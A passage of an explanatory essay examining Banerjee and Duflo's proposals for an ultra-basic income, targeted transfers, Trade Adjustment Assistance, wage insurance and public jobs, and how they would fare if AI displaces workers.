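The percentages compare each group with the control villages, and net revenue means sales minus costs, not counting the family's own labour as a cost. Most of the growth was in shops and other small retail businesses. People in the long-term villages did not work less overall. They spent fewer hours working for wages on other people's farms and more in their own businesses, and local wages rose. Total consumption rose by about 5 percent, too little to distinguish from zero, but people ate more protein and a more varied diet. They were also less depressed.

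When the researchers surveyed the three paid groups in late 2019 and early 2020, each had received roughly the same amount. The short-term and long-term groups had received it in the same monthly instalments and differed only in what they expected to receive next. Yet the short-term villages started far fewer businesses than the lump-sum villages. They apparently also started fewer than the long-term villages, though that difference could be due to chance.

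Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose opening a shop costs a household $2,900 at PPP. The lump sum is worth about $3,000 to an average household, which can open the shop at once. The monthly payments bring in about $131, so a household relying on them alone would have to save every dollar for 22 months. A household in the short-term group would then have nothing left to stock the shelves, and its payments would be about to stop, so it makes more sense to spend the money on food, school fees or the house. A household with ten more years of payments ahead has a reason to keep saving. The long-term recipients did put much more into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot.

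Lump sums were also far cheaper. Twelve years of payments will cost nearly $3,300 per adult, while a $500 lump sum did at least as much for business in the first two years. But the lump sum reduced depression only about half as much as the long-term income did. The researchers suggest this was because recipients who had invested their money knew they had nothing to fall back on if the business failed. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that during the pandemic the payments reduced hunger and improved mental well-being, although they did not replace all the income people lost.

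The finding on lump sums is a problem for the Indian proposal. Being able to withdraw 147 rupees a week from a cash machine gives people a reserve for bad times, but hardly enough to start a business. Banerjee and colleagues suggested in 2019 that recipients might choose to take several payments at once, which would help if the government could be trusted to keep paying. But a government may not maintain the payment's value. Iran introduced a nearly universal payment in 2011, worth about 29 percent of the median household's income, and then let inflation erode more than half of its value.

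The Kenyan business figures may also overstate what a government could achieve. Foreign donors supplied the money, which equalled 11 percent of household spending in the control villages, and no Kenyan paid more tax for it. If India paid for an ultra-basic income by ending subsidies, much of the new spending in one place would replace spending lost there or elsewhere. Some of the new shops may also have taken customers from nearby markets, since villagers spent a larger share of their money in their own villages. The researchers found no sign that neighbouring villages suffered, but their design was poorly suited to detecting such harm. The finding that people did not work less is more reliable, because it comes from recipients' own behaviour and agrees with many other trials.

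Later evidence on how long the gains last comes from one-off grants. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early results from a separate lump-sum programme in Siaya, where recipients were spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later. In Uganda, young people who received grants of about $375 earned more than those who did not for four years, but the others had largely caught up by the ninth year. After twelve years, during the pandemic, the men who had received grants were again ahead.

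GiveDirectly has put far more money into lump sums. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) describes a $198 million programme that is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. These grants may give people a start, but they don't provide the permanent income floor that Banerjee and Duflo want.

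### Can bad targeting beat no targeting?

Hanna and Olken, two of Banerjee's regular co-authors, pose the most serious challenge to an ultra-basic income. They accept that targeting in poor countries misses many of the poor, but argue that it may still do more good than paying everyone.

Hanna and Olken examined the proxy means test, the usual way to identify poor households where nobody can observe incomes. Officials visit households and record what they own, such as a television or a solid roof, and a formula uses this information to predict each household's consumption. Hanna and Olken built such formulas from half of the households in large Indonesian and Peruvian surveys, then tested them against the actual consumption of the other half. To reach 80 percent of the poor, a programme also had to include between 22 and 31 percent of the people who were not poor.

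They then fixed the total budget and asked how widely a government should spread it. To compare the options, they added up a measure of each household's well-being:

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

Here yᵢ is a household's income per person, bᵢ is its benefit per person, and ρ sets how much more a dollar matters to the poor. With ρ at 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with half the income. The programme that scored best on this measure paid only 19 percent of Indonesians and 18 percent of Peruvians. It missed 58 percent of the poor in Indonesia and 52 percent in Peru. It still did more good than a universal payment, because each household it reached received more than five times as much. Setting ρ to 1 or 5 led to similar conclusions. Abolishing the test would save little, because testing cost between 0.8 and 1.7 percent of the transfer budget.

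The result is strong if the measure is total well-being, but a programme that turns away more than half of the poor cannot guarantee anyone a minimum income. Total well-being gives no extra weight to certainty, and a farmer with a 42 percent chance of help can't plan on it. Hanna and Olken also acknowledge that similar people often get different treatment. When a programme wrongly includes 30 to 40 percent of the better-off, in about 30 percent of comparisons between Indonesians with similar incomes, one person is paid and the other is not. In Peru the figure is about 20 percent. Because Hanna and Olken use a single survey, they leave out the errors that build up as people's circumstances change.

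Defenders of universality also dispute the assumption that the budget is fixed. A payment that reaches the middle class has more powerful supporters, and voters may agree to spend more on it. The 2019 review cites a study of a Chinese cash programme in which a 1 percent increase in the share of people covered was associated with a budget increase of a third of a percent. If that relationship held all the way from a fifth of the population to everyone, the budget would grow by about 70 percent, but each recipient would still get only a third as much as before.

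Pranab Bardhan, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that India could instead fund a basic income with the large sums it spends on subsidies and tax exemptions for people who are already comfortable. The slides of the *D. T. Lakdawala Memorial Lecture 2019* (2019) put the cost of his proposal at 10 to 11 percent of GDP, more than twice that of the ultra-basic income. If the money came from the better-off, a universal payment would help the poor even though everyone received it. But the people who would lose their subsidies and exemptions are well placed to defend them, and Hanna and Olken could reply that the same money would do more good if the government targeted it at the poor.

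In Banerjee and Duflo's two-layer scheme, the ultra-basic income would reach people whom the tests missed, and targeted transfers would give more to those identified as poor. The weak point is the weekly trip to the cash machine, which has to deter a quarter of the population for the scheme to stay within its budget. Hanna and Olken describe an Indonesian experiment in which a small hurdle improved targeting. When households had to apply for a benefit in person, which took about three hours, the recipients were about 20 percent poorer than when officials enrolled people automatically. But the benefit was worth about $150 a year for six years, and better-off households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the means test that followed. In India, nobody would be refused, and people would have to make a trip every week to collect about $2.30. That might well deter a rich family, but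 it might also deter a day labourer who lives two hours from the nearest machine.

Even without that problem, the bottom layer alone would cost 4.9 percent of GDP. Ghatak and Muralidharan (2020), in *An Inclusive Growth Dividend*, propose a smaller universal payment alongside India's other programmes. VoxDev's *Inclusive growth dividend* (2020) puts it at 1 percent of GDP, which India could afford without abolishing the food subsidy. At 2016–17 prices, each Indian would have received about 1,170 rupees a year, or three rupees a day. That is too little to live on, but it might help a family to save or to eat a little better.

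## Job assistance, wage subsidies and public jobs for displaced workers

In rich countries, Banerjee and Duflo would spend far more on displaced workers instead of paying everyone. They start from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for American workers who lost their jobs to imports. These workers could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained for other work, and the government paid up to $10,000 a year for the training, but few people received any of this help. Banerjee and Duflo told Fitch that the regions hit hardest by trade received 23 cents per person in TAA money, while losing $549 per person in income.

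Banerjee and Duflo instead propose a "G.I. Bill" for the "veterans" of economic disruption in *Nobel Laureates* (2019), a Salt Lake Tribune essay adapted from the book. The name comes from the 1944 law that sent returning American soldiers to college and helped them buy homes. The government would pay for study at a public university, up to several thousand dollars a month, and help with the rent. Unemployment benefits would be generous, especially in the worst-hit counties. Few people look down on a veteran who accepts a college place, and Banerjee and Duflo chose the comparison because they want the public to see displaced workers as "society's fallen heroes" too.

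Congress has since let TAA lapse, and nobody who lost a job after 30 June 2022 can claim it. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the programme now serves only workers who had already been approved, and that the second Trump administration has proposed closing it altogether. Banerjee and Duflo's plan would therefore need a new law.

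### How much TAA helped

Their case for expanding TAA relies on a 2018 study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, who compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. When a group of workers petitioned for TAA, the Labor Department assigned an investigator to the case, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry. Workers could not choose their investigator, so the two groups should have been alike except in their chance of getting help. Directly comparing workers who got help with those who didn't would have been misleading, because people with poor job prospects have more reason to spend two years in training.

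Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 percent of petitions and strict ones 50 percent, and workers with lenient investigators go on to earn $10,000 more on average over ten years. Only 20 workers in every hundred got help because of the investigator they drew, so those 20 must account for the whole difference:

effect of TAA = difference in average earnings / difference in approval rates = $10,000 / 0.20 = $50,000

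The approval rates here are invented, but Hyman did estimate that TAA raised a worker's earnings by $50,000 over ten years. Banerjee and Duflo told Fitch that the $50,000 was the difference in earnings between applicants with lenient caseworkers and those with strict ones. That difference would be much smaller. They also spoke of 300,000 petitions, whereas Hyman followed about 300,000 workers.

The gain averages $5,000 a year, although people gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained. TAA also made them more likely to change industries and move to places with better jobs, so at least some of the people who stay put in a sticky economy will move if they get enough help. But the gain shrank over the decade. Hyman suspected that new technology was making the new skills obsolete too, which AI could do faster. Leibenluft notes that the gains faded only in states where training was short,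 so the gains from longer courses might last better. The estimate applies to borderline petitions, on which two investigators might disagree, so it is a weaker guide to the effect on workers whom any investigator would have approved.

The research firm Mathematica reached the opposite conclusion in a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department. It compared TAA participants with unemployed workers who had not taken part, and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time they spent training. The different time spans help reconcile the two results, since a course that costs money early and pays off later will look worse after four years than after ten. Mathematica also warned that the Great Recession might have distorted its results, and that participants might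 have differed from the comparison group in ways it could not observe. Hyman's estimate is the better guide because his method deals with that last problem.

Even if TAA helped the workers who got it, it did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

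Brookings' *Displaced workers need more than what economists are suggesting*, a reply to Banerjee and Duflo, pointed out that the procedure kept many people out. An employer, a union or a group of workers had to file a petition, and a federal agency then investigated whether trade had caused the layoff. If the agency approved the petition, state officials had to get a list of names from the employer and send out letters, often in technical language, and each worker had to report to a job centre by a deadline. The training was usually a course at a two-year college, although many displaced workers had been out of school for years and wanted a job quickly. Free university tuition would suit a 30-year-old better than it would suit one man whose employer had moved production to Mexico, and who sold his classic cars before he accepted that he would have to go back to school.

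Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, found a mixed record for government training in general but large, lasting gains from programmes that prepare carefully screened applicants for occupations in which local employers are hiring. AI makes it hard to know which occupations those will be. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that technical and health courses have a better record, while courses in sales or services probably do not raise wages. Yet technical jobs seem to be among the most exposed to AI. He recommends trying short courses and on-the-job training, so that people lose less if they choose the wrong occupation.

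### Wage subsidies and wage insurance

For older workers who will neither retrain nor move, Banerjee and Duflo propose a "Marshall Plan" for the affected regions, named after the American aid program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. It would include "significant subsidies for firms to keep older workers employed." They admit this is perhaps more controversial than the G.I. Bill.

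Suppose a 58-year-old machinist costs his employer $50,000 a year but brings in only $42,000 because imports have pushed prices down. The firm loses $8,000 a year by keeping him, so a $10,000 subsidy would make him worth keeping. If he would never work again after losing the job, the country would lose the $42,000 of output and pay him benefits as well. That is a reason to subsidize his job despite the usual objection that subsidies hold workers in an industry that ought to shrink. Losing the job might also shorten his life. The essay cites a study of mass layoffs in Pennsylvania in which long-serving workers were substantially more likely to die in the years just afterwards.

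Much of the money would go to jobs that were never at risk. If a factory has 100 older workers and would have dismissed 40 of them, paying $10,000 for each of the 100 comes to $25,000 per job saved. That may still be worth it, and limiting the subsidy to older workers in hard-hit regions reduces the waste. The scheme would work less well against AI. If software can do the machinist's job for a few hundred dollars a year, the government would have to pay nearly his whole wage, and the job would be unlikely to restore his standing because he would know that nobody needed his work.

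Wage insurance pays the worker instead of the firm, and only after the worker finds a new job. TAA began offering it in its current form in 2009 to people aged 50 and over, without requiring them to train. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

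In 2024 Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive published an evaluation comparing workers laid off just after turning 50, who could claim, with otherwise similar workers laid off just before, who could not. They found that eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years and added $18,000 to earnings over four years. The scheme brought the government more revenue than it cost. Writing for Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they presented the scheme as a new option for displaced workers.

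Part of the employment effect may arise because younger colleagues were in TAA classes instead of working. Even so, the result suggests that people around 50 do better when they can choose wage insurance over a course, which weakens the case for making college the centre of the plan for them. However, wage insurance has a fairness problem, because two people may do the same job for the same pay while only the one who used to earn more gets a supplement. It also doesn't help people who cannot find another job.

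### Public jobs

Banerjee and Duflo also want the government to fund useful work that needs many people, such as child care. Many families need these services but cannot afford them, so the state could create jobs without inventing pointless tasks.

Gene Sperling, who directed the White House's National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, develops a similar idea in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. He calls for millions of "double dignity jobs", which would give dignity to the workers and to the people they help. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism or cerebral palsy, but they have only about 1.5 million skilled support workers. Eight million pupils attend schools without a single counsellor. Sperling calculates that 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year, half as much as Andrew Yang's basic income.

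Dynan and colleagues ask whether a government could create such jobs quickly, without much training or equipment, and without displacing private firms. They think care for children and old people could meet these conditions, but road building no longer would, because construction now depends on skilled workers and machinery. The idea is also fairly popular. They cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future in which machines did almost all paid work. In it, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs as the best way to provide incomes, and 31 percent chose a universal payment.

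About 40 percent of disability support workers leave within a year, often for ordinary service jobs that pay better. Work that people leave so readily does not give them much social standing, so a public programme would have to pay well. Even then, a man who has built furniture for thirty years may not want to look after toddlers, and parents may not want him looking after their children.

### Taxing the rich first, then many more people

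Banerjee and Duflo would start with a higher income tax on top earners and a wealth tax, but they don't expect these to raise enough money. When American tax rates on high incomes were often 70 percent or more, they told Fitch, companies saw little point in paying enormous salaries. If those rates came back, the salaries would shrink, which would reduce inequality but raise little extra revenue.

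In 2017 taxes were 46 percent of GDP in Denmark and France, compared with about 27 percent in the United States. European governments collect most of that revenue from people with average earnings. Banerjee and Duflo want America to move in the same direction, but they know that voters distrust the government with their money. They therefore propose taxing the very rich first, spending the proceeds on programmes that visibly work, and only then asking "many more of us" to pay. This order is politically sensible, but it depends on the first programmes succeeding. A repeat of TAA, which hardly anyone could get, would leave voters less willing to pay for the next programme.

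AI could disrupt the second stage. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Average earners would have no gains to tax, so the rich would have to provide much more of the revenue. Dynan and colleagues assume that current law would tax this new capital income at only about 15 percent, which leaves room for an increase. But capital can move abroad, and higher taxes on it would discourage investment.

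### Respect as a matter of administration

Under England's Poor Law of 1834, officials made workhouses harsher than the life of the poorest labourer so that only desperate people would apply. Banerjee and Duflo think that modern welfare offices still treat applicants with this Victorian suspicion. In her conversation at the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Duflo said that what little help Americans hurt by trade received often came in humiliating forms, such as disability benefit. To get that benefit, a worker who could do a job has to persuade the state that he is unable to work.

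Such treatment also keeps people from claiming. According to the National Press Foundation's *Nobel Laureate Abhijit Banerjee*, Banerjee described a study of food assistance in Pennsylvania in which 82 percent of the eligible people researchers contacted still did not enrol. Refusals can also lose the governing party votes. In a study of the 2004 presidential election that Leibenluft cites, Yotam Margalit found that voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had turned down more of the workers who applied for TAA.

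The book describes a better approach in Sénart, near Paris, where a programme helped unemployed young people plan businesses. Its advisers began by asking the young people what they wanted to do, rather than telling them what they were fit for, and took the answers seriously. Many eventually chose an ordinary job or a course instead of starting a business. Duflo and her colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial and found that it raised employment and earnings. A rival scheme that selected the most motivated applicants had no such effect.

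Another French trial is less encouraging. Duflo, Bruno Crépon and three other economists studied intensive job-search help for young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. They varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help across 235 local areas, from none to all, so that they could compare people who got no help in areas with the programme to similar people in areas without it. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the advantage soon faded, and part of it had come at the expense of jobseekers who were not offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme's net benefit was very small.

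Hyman's result may have the same flaw, since he measured TAA's effect on applicants, not on the workers who competed with them for jobs. Wage subsidies and public jobs are less open to this objection because they can increase the number of jobs.

### Can anyone tell who lost a job to AI?

Banerjee's case for targeting assumes that governments can identify who will be hurt. He told a National Press Foundation audience about the victims of trade policy, "We know exactly where they are," and mentioned furniture makers in North Carolina and soybean farmers in Indiana.

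Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, doubts that this will be true of AI. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, he asks how an official could distinguish a worker displaced by technology from one whose employer was doing badly or who was incompetent. A firm may buy AI software, lose customers and reorganise in the same year, and even its managers may not know why a particular job went. Rajan expects this difficulty to create pressure for generous unemployment benefits regardless of why people lost their jobs, as a step towards a universal basic income. He worries that employers would then have to offer higher wages to attract people back to work, and would create fewer jobs.

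His objection applies strongly to a copy of TAA but much less to targeting in general. Even if nobody can say why someone lost a job, payroll records still show that they lost it and what it paid. Unemployment insurance already works on that basis. Leibenluft wants most help to be open to all displaced workers, not only those displaced by AI, because AI affects so many industries and because it would be perverse to treat a well-paid programmer displaced by AI more generously than a cleaner laid off for another reason. Dynan and colleagues suggest a middle course in which a government could reserve wage insurance for people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, worked in shrinking occupations or took large pay cuts afterwards.

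Banerjee and Duflo could accept any of these rules and still give more to the furniture worker than to the young New Yorker. But the help would come only after the damage occurs, unless governments can learn to predict which occupations AI will hit.

People who never had the job are harder to help. Tawil cites Stanford research in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment among older workers did not change. If firms adapt to AI by hiring fewer beginners, a G.I. Bill for displaced workers could cover the people they turn away only if it did not require them to have lost a job.

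### If work disappears from most occupations

Retraining and wage insurance depend on other jobs being available. If AI removed work from most occupations at once, retrained workers would have few jobs to move into, and help with job-hunting would mostly determine who got the remaining vacancies, as it partly did in France. Unemployment benefits that never ended would become a basic income for people without work.

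The worst scenario in Dynan and colleagues' paper is much milder. Over thirty years, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points and labour force participation falls by 4, while GDP ends up 35 percent higher than it otherwise would have been. That might mean around ten million fewer workers, so Sperling's 20 million public jobs would be more than enough. Dynan and colleagues also consider abolishing payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent.

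Banerjee and Duflo argue that helping only those who need it saves money, but that would stop being true if enough workers lost their jobs. The $3 trillion that Yang's basic income would cost could instead pay for 40 million public jobs at $75,000 each, enough for about a quarter of American workers. If more than a quarter needed a public job, the jobs would cost more than the basic income. A richer country might still prefer the jobs, because they would provide care and teaching and give each worker a far higher income.

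Dynan and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting people retire earlier. In Germany, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that people who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job did not. Retirement didn't give the unemployed any work, but they were no longer expected to have it. A pension might restore the standing of a displaced worker of 60 more cheaply than a subsidised job, though it would not be a solution for someone of 25.
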